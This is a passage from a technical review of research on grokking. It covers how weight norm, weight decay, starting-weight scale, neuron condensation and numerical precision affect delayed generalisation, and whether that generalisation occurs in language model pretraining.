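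### How much compactness can vary without affecting the answers

Manning-Coe and colleagues found no relation between compressibility and test loss in their main addition runs. However, test performance varied too little for compressibility to explain much of it. Every network reached 100 percent accuracy, and final losses were within 5 percent of each other across starting points. The result is therefore weak evidence against a link between compactness and generalisation.

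Their score cannot be used to compare memorising networks with generalising ones either, because it depends on test accuracy. A network with 2 percent test accuracy could not score much above 1.02, even if most of its weights were useless. The score rose as the networks generalised, but partly because test accuracy was rising, so its later changes are more informative. In the grokking runs on addition, the score peaked at 67 percent above its final level just after the network generalised, then declined while the neurons became more specialised in single frequencies. Steady runs had a similar peak, 50 percent above the final level. By this measure, the network was most compact soon after it had learned the rule, and further training made it harder to prune.

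They also found no relation between compressibility and the LLC. The LLC depends on how freely the weights can move near their trained values, while compressing the network by pruning sets some of them to zero. A group of neurons might have weights that can change in offsetting ways without affecting the output, which lowers the LLC, even though the network needs all of those neurons at roughly their present size.

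The LLC can also differ widely between networks that generalise equally well. Cullen and colleagues trained networks of several widths on modular addition and found that the final LLC grew in proportion to width, even though all the networks generalised. The wider networks did not just contain the small network's solution plus idle neurons.

None of this contradicts the fall in complexity within a run. A network can stop storing individual answers and still encode the rule inefficiently, with duplicate neurons or more frequencies than it needs. The within-run experiments support the claim that the rule takes up less of a given network than the memorised answers did, but not the claim that, in general, the more compact of two networks has learned more of the rule.

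*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) mentions a case where such a ranking fails. When fitted to a wave-shaped function, a wide network that memorised the data had a lower LLC than a small model that could express the wave directly, because so many of the wide network's weights could change without any effect. A complexity score for a finished network is therefore hard to interpret without a score for the same network from when it was still memorising.

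## Grokking that does not depend on shrinking the weights

If training reaches the rule because the rule is compact, something in training must favour compact solutions. The circuit efficiency theory attributes this to weight decay, which favours a small weight norm. But networks can also grok without weight decay, sometimes while their weight norm grows. Such experiments help separate a preference for compact solutions from a preference for small weights.

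### Large starting weights

The idea that the weight norm controls grokking comes largely from *Omnigrok* by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022). They trained networks at a series of fixed norms, rescaling all the weights after every step. The training loss was high at small norms and close to zero at every norm above a certain value. The test loss was lowest near that value and rose on both sides of it. A network with a large norm can therefore fit its training data and still fail on new inputs.

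This suggests a simple explanation of the delay. A network that starts with large weights finds a memorising solution nearby. Its loss is then almost zero, so the data hardly change it any further. Weight decay slowly shrinks the weights until they reach the norm at which the network generalises. If the starting norm is w₀, the generalising norm is w_c and the rate of decay is γ, then

time to generalise ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ.

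Halving the weight decay should double the delay. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), the time a transformer took to learn addition with 113 numbers roughly followed this pattern. Raising the weight decay tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, cut the time only sixfold, from 12,700 steps to 2,100, but the norms at which the networks memorised and generalised had also changed.

Liu and colleagues used their explanation to produce grokking on ordinary data. They enlarged the starting weights of an image classifier and trained it on 1,000 MNIST digits instead of 60,000. The classifier fitted the training digits quickly but improved on the test images much later. A network trained on 1,000 film reviews, with starting weights six times the usual size, fitted the data within 100 steps and began to generalise at around step 1,000, though without a sharp jump. A third network, which predicted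 a property of molecules, showed a delay in generalising without any weight decay.

They could also remove the delay by holding a transformer's norm at 80 percent of its usual starting value. Training and test accuracy on modular addition then rose almost together. The norm never shrank during training, so a small norm may help a network generalise even when training doesn't shrink it.

### Holding the norm at different levels

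Networks trained under similar conditions tend to generalise at similar weight norms. Manir and Rupa found that this norm varied by about 15 percent across five networks of equal width. Truong and colleagues found that it varied by only 1 to 2 percent when they changed the amount of training data but kept the task and weight decay the same. It looks as if the norm must reach a threshold before the network generalises.

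But networks still generalised when Truong and colleagues held the norm fixed at other values, only later if it was higher. On addition with 59 numbers, the times were:

| Norm, relative to its usual value at generalisation | Median steps to generalise |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

At the highest norm, grokking happened only after 20,000 steps, so stopping the runs then would have made that norm seem to prevent it. Rescaling the weights once, without constraining them afterwards, had little effect because training soon returned them to their usual size.

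The effect also depends on whether the network uses layer normalisation, as many transformers do. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size, which cancels much of the effect of larger weights. In a transformer with layer normalisation, holding one group of weights above its usual norm at most doubled the time to generalise. Without layer normalisation, a total norm 15 percent above the usual value raised that time from 6,608 steps to 73,966.

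The norm therefore affects the timing of grokking, at least in some networks. But this is weak evidence that compactness is the cause, because the size of the delay is hard to explain by description length. Holding the norm 30 percent higher made generalisation take almost seven times as long, yet multiplying every weight by 1.3 adds only one number to a network's description.

### From fixed features to learned features

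Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer a different reason why large starting weights cause a delay. If each weight moves only slightly from its random starting value, the output changes almost in proportion:

output ≈ starting output + sum of (sensitivity to each weight × change in that weight).

The sensitivities depend on the input and on the random starting weights, and they act as a fixed set of features. Training can only change how much the network uses each feature, which is called lazy training. A large network can fit its training answers this way, but it will do badly on new inputs unless the random features happen to suit the task. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features.

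Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits the data lazily and learns useful features later. Large starting weights make training lazier, and so does multiplying the network's output by a large constant. They could therefore change the delay before generalisation without changing the starting norm of the weights. A smaller multiplier made the delay disappear on MNIST and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

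Their main counterexample to the norm explanation is a network with 100 neurons that learned addition with 23 numbers. It trained on 90 percent of the addition table by plain gradient descent, without weight decay. It still generalised late, and its weight norm rose during training. The loss was the squared distance between each score and a fixed target, so the norm did not rise simply because the scores kept growing. The efficiency theory was designed for a different loss and for training with weight decay, but this result shows that it cannot explain all grokking.

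Weight decay still matters in this account because it keeps the weights moving, which ends lazy training sooner. In the transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising the output multiplier from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), a mathematical analysis, likewise describes a fast lazy phase followed by a slow drift towards a rich solution, and weight decay can trigger or speed up this drift.

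The account has exceptions too. The same transformer stopped behaving lazily early in training but still grokked, so Kumar and colleagues call the transition sufficient but not necessary for grokking. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) shows delayed generalisation in linear models, which have no features to learn. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) adds that the effects of the output multiplier can be confused with those of other training settings.

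### More compact with a larger norm

The solution that Kumar and colleagues' networks reach can be more compact even though its norm is larger. They show how in a simple task where the answer depends on the input x only through one direction, β:

y = ½(β · x)².

Each neuron's weights can be drawn as an arrow. At the start, the arrows point in all directions equally. The test loss is zero when every arrow lies along β, in either direction, the arrows average to zero, and their lengths have the right overall scale. This alignment is a form of condensation, and the matrix that describes the spread of the arrows then has rank 1.

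An example with two neurons shows why the norm need not fall. Suppose their arrows start as (1, 0) and (0, 1) and end as (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The norm doubles from 1.4 to 2.8, but the arrows now lie along one line instead of two.

By a rough count, the rule can also take fewer numbers to describe than the lazy solution. Starting from known random weights, a purely lazy solution adds one fixed pattern of changes for each training example, so 500 examples can require 500 numbers. If the input has 50 values, the direction β takes 50 numbers, and a network with 100 neurons aligned along it also needs a length for each neuron, which makes 150 in total. Kumar and colleagues did not measure description length, and some of these numbers may need more precision than others. But their theory predicts grokking when the number of examples is roughly between the number of input values and the square of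 that number, and in much of that range the aligned solution needs fewer numbers.

Lazy-to-rich training therefore contradicts the idea that compactness means a small weight norm, but the generalising solution may still be compact. It also weakens the claim that compactness drives grokking. The network learns new features because its initial ones fit the task badly, and the compactness of the result may be a by-product.

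### Rounding errors that stop training

Without weight decay, many networks memorise the training data but never generalise, even in very long runs. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces many of these failures to the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

Networks usually turn scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. It raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose the right answer on a 113-number clock leads every other answer by 25 points. The results for the other 112 answers then add up to less than two billionths of the right answer's result. Numbers stored in 32 bits have about seven significant digits, so the computer rounds the right answer's probability to exactly 1. The loss for that example becomes zero, and so does the signal that would strengthen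 its right answer. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

Networks reach this point because, once every training answer is right, scaling up all the scores lowers the loss without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that training soon consisted largely of this scaling, especially in the output layer. With enough data, networks began to generalise without weight decay, then stopped improving as rounding errors affected more of the training examples. They stopped later when the calculation used 64-bit numbers.

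Two changes to training tested the explanation:

- StableMax replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows in a straight line for positive scores. Networks that had previously only memorised then grokked without weight decay, and their norm rose substantially.
- ⊥Grad removes the part of each update that merely makes the weights larger or smaller along their current direction. Networks then generalised without first going through a long period of overfitting, and one reached 100 percent test accuracy within 400 steps.

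The first change shows that rounding errors can prevent grokking, and the second shows that useless scaling can delay it. Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay works by limiting both. They also removed the delay by representing each number as 14 random binary digits instead of 113 separate inputs, which made the table harder to memorise.

A rising norm in the StableMax runs does not by itself refute the efficiency theory, because the scores could rise too. In the earlier example, the memorising circuit needed a norm of 2 for each point of score and the generalising circuit needed a norm of 1. A network that memorises with a score of 10 therefore has a norm of 20. If it switches to the rule while the score grows to 40, its norm rises to 40, but the norm per point halves. Earlier theory cited by Prieto and colleagues shows that many networks keep increasing the lead of the right answers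 relative to the network's norm after fitting the data, given the usual loss and exact arithmetic. Training on the loss alone can therefore lead to an efficient solution, until rounding errors stop the process.

Later work supports part of this explanation. Spikes in the training loss often accompany grokking without weight decay, and some researchers had proposed them as its cause. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) found that calculating only the final scores and loss in 64 bits removes the spikes. But useless scaling may not be the only cause of the delay. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), a method intended to produce feature learning sped up grokking more than ⊥Grad across four tasks.

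Prieto and colleagues explain why learning slows or stops, but not why the network eventually learns the general rule. Their results are therefore compatible with a preference for compact solutions, but do not test for one.

### Penalties on other properties

The most direct way to separate compactness from the norm is to replace weight decay with a penalty on something else. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) tried two such penalties in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*. The first, on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, favours solutions with many zeros. The second, on the total strength of the independent patterns in each weight matrix, favours low rank.

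Both produced grokking in networks that learned addition with 97 numbers from 40 percent of the table. With the first penalty, the ordinary norm grew while the network generalised. Notsawo and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, training has two phases. It first fits the data close to the starting weights. It then moves slowly among solutions that fit the data until the penalised quantity is nearly as small as possible. The second phase takes a time proportional to

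1 / (learning rate × strength of the penalty),

where the learning rate is the size of each training step. If the solution with the smallest penalty is also the one that generalises, the result is grokking.

The solution with the smallest norm can be wrong. Suppose two unknown numbers satisfy 2a + b = 4 and their true values are (2, 0). The solution with the smallest norm is (1.6, 0.8), whose norm is 1.79 compared with 2 for the true solution, so weight decay leads to the wrong answer. A penalty on the sum of absolute values leads to the right one, because that sum is 2 for the true solution and 2.4 for the other.

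Notsawo and colleagues demonstrated this with 30 measurements of 100 unknown numbers, only five of which were not zero. With the penalty on absolute values, the model first matched the measurements and much later found the five numbers. Recording which five takes about 26 bits, plus the bits for their values, so the correct solution is compact. With weight decay alone, the error on the unknowns dropped suddenly but the model never recovered them, which they call "grokking without understanding". They prove that, with fewer measurements than unknowns, weight decay generally cannot find the true solution in this kind of model.

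These experiments are good evidence that a preference for compactness can cause grokking, and that a small norm is a poor substitute for compactness in some tasks. But the kind of compactness has to match the task. A penalty that favoured zeros did not produce grokking when the hidden structure was a low-rank matrix, unless that matrix also had very few nonzero entries. The penalty also need not concern compactness. When Notsawo and colleagues penalised a network for getting the slopes of the target function wrong, a stronger penalty again made it generalise sooner. Their theorem applies to many penalties, not just those that favour compactness.

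The preference can also come from the network's design. Notsawo and colleagues represented each unknown as the product of several weights and started with small values. Plain gradient descent, without any penalty, then found solutions with many zeros.

### Training with no added penalty

Weight decay still makes grokking much more dependable. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a model with about 12,000 weights to add numbers modulo 10. The model grokked in two of ten runs without weight decay and in nine of ten with it set to 0.1. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, none of five runs without weight decay generalised within 15,000 passes through the data, while all the runs with a small amount did.

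Networks that generalise without weight decay may still become more compact. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tracked the effective rank of the weights during grokking. Without weight decay, the networks generally did not develop a low-rank solution. But when they trained on 90 percent of the data, their effective rank fell as they generalised, even without weight decay. Weight decay therefore cannot explain every fall in rank. The experiment does not show whether the falling rank helped the networks generalise, because the rank was not held fixed as the norm was in Truong and colleagues' work.

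The rule may also be less stable without weight decay. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) continued training a network after it had grokked without weight decay. The network's norm kept rising, and its test accuracy eventually collapsed. In an otherwise identical run with a little weight decay, test accuracy stayed high.

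## How condensed neurons favour rules over memorised answers

A network can also become more compact when many of its neurons come to compute the same thing. This happens in condensation, when the neurons' incoming weight vectors line up along a few shared directions.

Suppose one neuron has incoming weights of 1 and 2, and another has 2 and 4. For any input, the second neuron's output is twice the first's. If their outgoing weights are 3 and 1, together they contribute five times the first neuron's output, so the first neuron could do the work of both with an outgoing weight of 5. In the same way, two neurons could replace 200 whose incoming weights point in only two directions.

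A condensed network also takes fewer bits to specify, because only the combined contribution of each group of neurons affects its answers. Researchers who study condensation propose that such a network tends to fit its data with a rule because it has few distinct features, which leave little room to store each answer separately.

### Why small starting weights align neurons

*An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025), by Xu, Zhang and Zhou, starts from the fact that the neurons in a layer are interchangeable and all follow the same equation of motion during training. If that equation has only a few stable end points and there are many neurons, many of them must end up at the same ones.

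Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, write out the equation for a network with one layer of neurons that output zero for negative totals. Let a be a neuron's outgoing weight, r the length of its incoming arrow and θ the arrow's direction. Leaving out weight decay, they change at these rates:

rate of change of a = −2r × q(θ)

rate of change of r = −2a × q(θ)

rate of change of θ = −2(a/r) × p(θ)

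Here q(θ) measures how closely the output of a neuron pointing in direction θ matches the network's current errors, and p(θ) is the slope of q. A neuron with a positive outgoing weight turns towards the nearest peak of q, where its output would best cancel those errors.

How fast a neuron turns depends on the ratio a/r, so if a and r are both 100 times smaller, it turns just as fast but contributes 10,000 times less to the output. Neurons with small starting weights therefore turn long before the network begins to fit the data. The errors hardly change in that time, so all the neurons keep turning toward the same few directions. With large starting weights, the network fits the data before the neurons have turned far. The errors then almost vanish and the turning nearly stops, which is the lazy training described earlier.

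The smaller the starting weights, the longer the network takes to begin fitting the data. The 2025 overview also describes a case where early alignment harms the final result.

### Weight decay in three stages

Weight decay can produce condensation from large starting weights too. Xu and colleagues trained 200 neurons on four points from a curve that is flat in the middle and rises in a straight line on each side. Two neurons are enough to draw it. Training took 80,000 steps and went through three stages:

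1. In the fitting stage, the training loss reached its minimum by step 447, while the neurons still pointed in all directions.
2. In the compression stage, until about step 16,000, weight decay shrank the neurons' contributions. The directions began to narrow but remained spread out.
3. In the condensation stage, the sizes of the contributions hardly changed, but the neurons kept turning until they formed tight groups.

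The second stage prepares the third because weight decay never lets the error reach zero. For a single training example, the remaining error is roughly

error ≈ target × d / (K + d),

where d is the strength of weight decay and K measures how strongly the output responds to changes in the weights. With d at 0.001 and K at 1, the error is about 0.1 percent of the target. If the weights shrink until K is 0.1, it grows to about 1 percent. A larger error pulls the neurons more strongly towards the directions that would reduce it. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a given set of errors, the pull has at most four peaks and troughs per training example, so at most 16 for their four points. They also prove that neurons close enough to an attracting direction draw together exponentially fast, provided that this direction moves slowly.

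The test loss fell late, as in grokking, and the final curve was close to the true one. An otherwise identical network without weight decay fitted the points quickly but never condensed. A third network, with starting weights about 24 times smaller and no weight decay, also formed two main groups but fitted the points more slowly.

Most of the alignment happened after the weights had nearly stopped shrinking, so condensation is more than a side effect of shrinking weights. But the final directions need not be those of the true rule, since on three other curves the networks condensed into more directions than the curve required. Xu and colleagues do not prove that the attracting directions match the target, and their theory does not cover transformers.

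### Stable rank

To follow condensation in a large network, researchers often use the stable rank of a weight matrix. Like the effective rank described earlier, it takes into account the strengths of the independent patterns that make up the matrix:

stable rank = sum of the squared strengths / square of the largest strength.

A matrix with four patterns of strength 3 has a stable rank of 36/9, or 4. If the strengths are 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the ordinary rank is still 4, but the stable rank is 45.52/36, or about 1.26. When all the neurons in a layer point along one line, the stable rank is 1.

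A low stable rank does not prove that neurons have condensed into a few groups. A thousand neurons could point in a thousand different directions within a plane, and their stable rank would still be at most 2. Researchers therefore also compare the directions of individual neurons, using a score that is 1 when two neurons point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

### Composing or copying

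Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, tested whether small starting weights lead a transformer to learn a rule. Four symbols stood for operations on a number x:

| Symbol | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | x + 5 | x + 1 | x − 2 | x − 8 |

Each input contained a number between 20 and 99 followed by two of these symbols, surrounded by irrelevant numbers. The network had to apply both operations, so 50 followed by 1 and 2 gives 56. Of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols, 14 had correct answers in the training data. The pair 3, 4 always had a false answer, x − 6 instead of x − 10, and the pair 4, 3 never appeared.

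After training, the researchers tested the network on the pair 4, 3. A network that had learned the separate operations would answer x − 10, while one that treated the pair as the mirror image of 3, 4 would copy that pair's false answer, x − 6. Transformers with small starting weights mostly answered x − 10, and those with larger ones mostly answered x − 6. With still larger starting weights, deep networks did badly even on pairs they had trained on. GPT-2, a 2019 language model design, showed the same trend when trained on this task.

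For each random starting point, the researchers trained networks with nine step sizes and reported the highest accuracy for each of the two answers. The results therefore show how accurate networks can get on each answer at a given starting scale, and a single ordinary run may give a less clear result.

The networks that composed the operations combined the number with each symbol separately in their first layer. Their internal signals were nearly parallel for different inputs that led to the same result. For example, 36 followed by the symbols 3 and 3 gives 32, as does 30 followed by 2 and 2. The networks that copied first merged the two symbols into one signal that did not depend on the symbols' order. In the first attention layer, the weights of the composing networks condensed into a few directions, while those of the copying networks had no obvious alignment. The encodings of the numbers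 did not condense, since the numbers must remain distinguishable, but small starting weights arranged them in numerical order.

The copied answer, which Zhang and colleagues call memorisation, also follows a pattern in the data. The training set contains five other pairs of different symbols in both orders, and each gives the same result either way. A network that treats order as irrelevant will answer x − 6. The experiment is therefore partly a choice between two rules. Composing is the more compact rule because it needs four operations and one exception, while copying needs ten operations, one for each unordered pair. Storing every answer individually would take up to 1,200 entries. The experiment fits the idea that small starting weights favour compact solutions, but copying is a weaker example of memorisation than the lists of answers in grokking experiments.

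Zhang and colleagues also compared transformers on three artificial language and reasoning datasets. Networks with small starting weights and strong weight decay did better than those with large starting weights and weak decay. On one dataset, both kinds of network scored over 99 percent on familiar kinds of sentence, but the first kind did clearly better on new combinations. These comparisons changed both settings at once. Xu and colleagues later changed only weight decay on the four-operation task, keeping the starting weights and data the same. This time the data contained no false answers, and both 3, 4 and 4, 3 were missing from training. The network trained with weight decay condensed and was far more accurate on the two missing pairs, but there was only one run of each kind.

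### Weight decay for a quarter of training

The studies of condensation above share an author, Zhi-Qin John Xu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, so an outside test is useful. Ali (2026) provides one in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, using a harder version of the task. Each of eight symbols stood for a random reordering of 16 items, and a small transformer had to apply two reorderings in turn. It trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of symbols and was tested on the other 19. Specifying the eight reorderings takes about 354 bits, compared with about 1,990 for the 45 combined reorderings in the training data, so the rule is again the more compact solution.

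Ali asked when during training weight decay matters. Some runs had it for only 5,000 of their 20,000 steps, at four times the strength, so the total amount was the same as in runs that had it throughout:

| Steps with weight decay | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| 0–5,000 | 0.15 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 0.93 |
| 15,000–20,000 | 0.74 |
| All 20,000, at a quarter of the strength | 0.91 |

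Applying weight decay for a quarter of training therefore worked as well as applying it throughout, since the gap between 0.93 and 0.91 is too small to be meaningful with three runs of each kind. In a deeper, four-layer network, applying it in the middle of training worked much better, reaching an accuracy of about 0.50, compared with about 0.15 when it was applied throughout.

The failure of the earliest window is harder to explain. Accuracy rose to 0.61 when the window started at step 100 and to 0.93 when it started at step 400. Ali argues that the first few hundred steps are too early because the network has not yet memorised anything that weight decay could remove. But the window from 0 to 5,000 also covers steps 400 to 5,000, so by that reasoning it should have worked too. Strong weight decay may instead do lasting harm if it acts from the first step. In another of Ali's experiments,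 applying weight decay at three-quarters of that strength throughout training gave an accuracy of only 0.28.

### Moderate starting weights and moderate condensation

Ali's results also complicate the advice to start with small weights. The standard starting weight has a typical size of 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron. With weight decay in a well-placed window, Ali trained 12 networks at each of several starting scales. At 1.1 times the standard size, all 12 learned the rule, with an average accuracy of 97 percent. At half the standard size, eight of the 12 scored above 50 percent, and the average was 64 percent. Some of these networks reached at least 99 percent, so networks with small starting weights could learn the rule, but they did so less reliably.

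Ali suggests that small starting weights slow down learning the rule more than they slow down memorisation. The rule needs two layers to work together, and each layer's learning signal passes through the other's weights. In a simplified model, halving the starting weights makes the rule take four times as long to learn but doesn't change the speed of memorisation. Ali attributes the four failures to unlucky starting weights. Lack of time is probably not the cause, because Ali estimates that the rule should be half formed after about 640 steps at this scale, and the runs lasted 20,000.

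If condensation by itself favoured rules, the most condensed networks should generalise best. Ali tested this in 40 runs with different strengths of weight decay, using a condensation index equal to the square of the summed pattern strengths divided by the sum of their squares. For the strengths 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the index is 2.2. In these networks it could range from 1 to 64, and a lower value means more condensed weights. Ali measured it a fifth of the way through training:

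| Weight decay | Average condensation index | Final accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.14 |
| 0.0003 | 38.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.001 | 32.5 | 0.93 |
| 0.003 | 25.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 21.6 | 0.11 |

Accuracy rises as the weights condense, but only up to a point. Ali describes the last two rows as a collapse, in which weight decay shrinks the weights too far. This is consistent with the claim that the rule is more compact than memorised answers, because that claim compares only solutions that fit the training data. But it means that condensation alone isn't enough to judge how well a network has learned a rule.

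Ali did not find the timing effect in modular arithmetic. On addition with 67 numbers, a network with weight decay throughout training generalised at about step 700. A network with weight decay only in a window from 10 to 60 percent of the way through training took about 3,500 steps. Ali concludes that grokking needs continuous weight decay. However, if these runs lasted 20,000 steps, like Ali's other runs with a window, weight decay in the second network began only at step 2,000, long after the first network had generalised. The comparison would then be weak evidence on whether a window at the right time could be enough.

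### First trials in language models

In *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to language models. They trained two models with 0.9 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, and two with 2.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens. One model in each pair had standard settings, and the other had smaller starting weights and ten times as much weight decay. They then fine-tuned all four with a shorter round of training on examples of instructions and good responses.

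After fine-tuning, the models with the new settings did better on nearly every test. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the new settings raised the score from 21.8 to 40.2 percent for the smaller size and from 52.8 to 63.8 percent for the larger. Before fine-tuning, the two smaller models had hardly differed, with scores of 1.9 and 2.4 percent. Hang and colleagues suspect that the quality of the training text limited both models.

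These gains seem to come mostly from weight decay. In the larger pair, the starting weights differed only by a factor of about two, because much smaller weights had made training unstable. Hang and colleagues also trained 15 models with 180 million weights, one for each combination of five starting scales and three strengths of weight decay. With the strongest decay, average scores stayed between 35.2 and 35.8 percent at every starting scale. With a tenth of that decay, scores ranged from 30.0 to 32.7 percent. The attention weights of the better models were more aligned and closer to low rank, as one would expect if condensation helped. But the experiments do not separate condensation from other effects of strong weight decay.

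### Changing only the starting weights

In the follow-up study, *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) varied only the starting scale of the weights. They trained models on 36 billion tokens, starting the weights at a typical size of either 1/√n or 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to a layer. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, the second is about 45 times smaller, far outside the range that Ali tested.

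Smaller starting weights lowered the loss on new text by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion weights, so the typical probability of the correct next token rose by about 5 percent. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the loss fell by only 0.003. Hang and colleagues traced the smaller improvement to two features of the standard transformer design.

The first is a small constant in the normalisation step, which rescales signals to a standard size by dividing them by

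√(average squared signal + ε).

The constant ε, usually 0.00001, prevents division by zero. With 2,048 inputs and standard starting weights, the average squared signal is about 0.0005, so ε has little effect. With the smaller weights, the average falls to about 0.00000024, much less than ε, so the signals come out at about 15 percent of their intended size. Reducing ε to one trillionth lowered the loss by about 0.038 in the model with small starting weights and by about 0.001 in the standard one.

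The other obstacle is the attention sink, the tendency of language models to direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Smaller starting weights increased this share. Hang and colleagues added gates that can turn down the output of each attention head. The gates lowered the loss by another 0.047 with small starting weights, compared with 0.004 with standard ones.

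With both changes, the advantage of small starting weights persisted as the models grew. Hang and colleagues estimate that it was about as large as the advantage of making the model 79 percent larger. Starting weights below 1/n made the results worse again. Each transformer layer adds its output to the signal passing through it, and with very small weights the layers add almost nothing early in training.

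### Gains in facts as well as reasoning

Hang and colleagues argue that small starting weights help most with reasoning, because they lead a model to look for a few rules behind the text instead of memorising it. They compared two models with 1.5 billion weights, both with the new design:

| Test | What it covers | Standard start (%) | Small start (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | School science | 27.28 | 29.01 | 1.73 |
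| TriviaQA | Recalled facts | 8.80 | 13.00 | 4.20 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 25.32 | 27.11 | 1.79 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday situations | 38.74 | 43.38 | 4.64 |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning problems | 28.18 | 29.50 | 1.32 |
| SocialIQA | Social situations | 40.17 | 40.22 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 2.70 | 7.60 | 4.90 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 6.00 | 10.00 | 4.00 |

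The gain on TriviaQA is about the same as on the two mathematics tests, although TriviaQA mostly asks for individual facts, which a model cannot work out from a rule. Scores rose by little more than one point on the mixed reasoning problems and hardly at all on the questions about social situations. The school mathematics score almost tripled, while the TriviaQA score rose by about half, but these ratios mean little because all three scores are low.

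The table fits the simpler explanation that small starting weights produce a better language model in general. A larger model would also improve at both facts and mathematics. Isolating the effect on rules would require comparing a model that has small starting weights to a larger standard model that predicts text equally well. If the model with small starting weights were better at reasoning and worse at recalling facts, that would support the compactness account.

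Hang and colleagues also compared the two models' predictions for four billion tokens of new text. Most predictions hardly changed or became slightly worse, and a minority improved a lot. Predictions improved most for fairly difficult tokens and less for the most difficult ones, which were often fragments or rare symbols. In one example, a short calculus derivation about a quadratic function, the model improved on the steps that follow from earlier lines. This suggests better use of context, but the tokens were ranked by difficulty, and fairly difficult tokens can include memorised facts, such as a moderately well-known name, as well as tokens that follow from a rule.

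### From simple to richer weights

In both models, the stable rank of the weight matrices started high because the weights were random. With small starting weights, it dropped steeply early in training as the rows of the matrices lined up in a few groups, then climbed as the groups loosened, so the weights became simpler and then more complex. With standard starting weights, the stable rank only declined slowly.

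The finished model with small starting weights was therefore not at its most condensed. Hang and colleagues do not claim that it was, and propose instead that the order in which a model learns is what matters. If its complexity can grow only gradually, it must first fit the text with the simplest patterns available and add more complicated ones later. This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it, because the starting weights changed both the path through training and the quality of the final model.

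This sequence is also the reverse of the one DeMoss and colleagues found in grokking, where complexity rose while the network memorised and fell as it generalised. In the language models, the stable rank fell before most of the learning took place and rose while their performance improved. The language models also went through their training text only once, whereas grokking takes many passes through the same examples.

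## Does delayed generalisation occur in language models?

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. The evidence for grokking during pretraining is weak. Transformers of the same design grok when researchers train them for many passes on artificial facts, but the delays reported for ordinary pretraining are either mild or depend on how the researchers sorted their examples.

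Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) write in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that all attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed. They argue that grokking appears mostly on small artificial datasets and that researchers usually have to enlarge the starting weights to produce it on other data.

It is also unclear what grokking would look like in pretraining. In the small experiments, a network trains on the same cells of a table thousands of times, and the test cells come from the same table. A language model trains on most of its text about once, so it has no long period of further training on data it has already fitted. Its text mixes novels, program code and chemistry, which it may learn at different times, so the overall loss can hide a delay in any one of them. The tests also differ from the training task, so a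 model that predicts text well may fail an exam question because it does not yet follow instructions.

### Delays in OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in separate parts of the data. They studied OLMoE, a language model with seven billion weights whose developers published copies saved during pretraining. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them to process each token.

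Li and colleagues took ten evenly spaced copies, or checkpoints, and examined four domains: mathematics, program code, commonsense questions and organic chemistry. For each domain they used 10,000 samples of pretraining text and a standard benchmark, and proceeded as follows:

1. They measured the loss on every training sample at each checkpoint. A sample counted as memorised from the first checkpoint at which its loss was below a cut-off and stayed within 0.05 of its final value from then on.
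2. They fine-tuned each checkpoint briefly so that it could follow instructions, then tested it on the benchmark. They recorded when each question became reliably correct, allowing at most one later error.
3. They grouped the training samples by when the model memorised them, and the test questions by when they became reliably correct.
4. They paired each training group with one test group, using a separate model to find the pairing with the greatest similarity in meaning.

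In the four mathematics pairs that Li and colleagues show, test accuracy jumps after the training loss has levelled off. The delay is longer for the groups memorised later, which they attribute to harder material. Across whole domains, benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised many samples, and mathematics and code required more memorised samples than the other two domains. Li and colleagues call this local grokking. They accept that a single jump for most of the data at once does not occur in pretraining.

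The checkpoints are too far apart to measure the delays precisely. Some of the groups date from steps 125,000, 245,000, 490,000 and 615,000, which suggests a spacing of about 120,000 steps. A delay of one checkpoint could be anywhere from almost zero to about 240,000 steps.

### How sorting produces a jump

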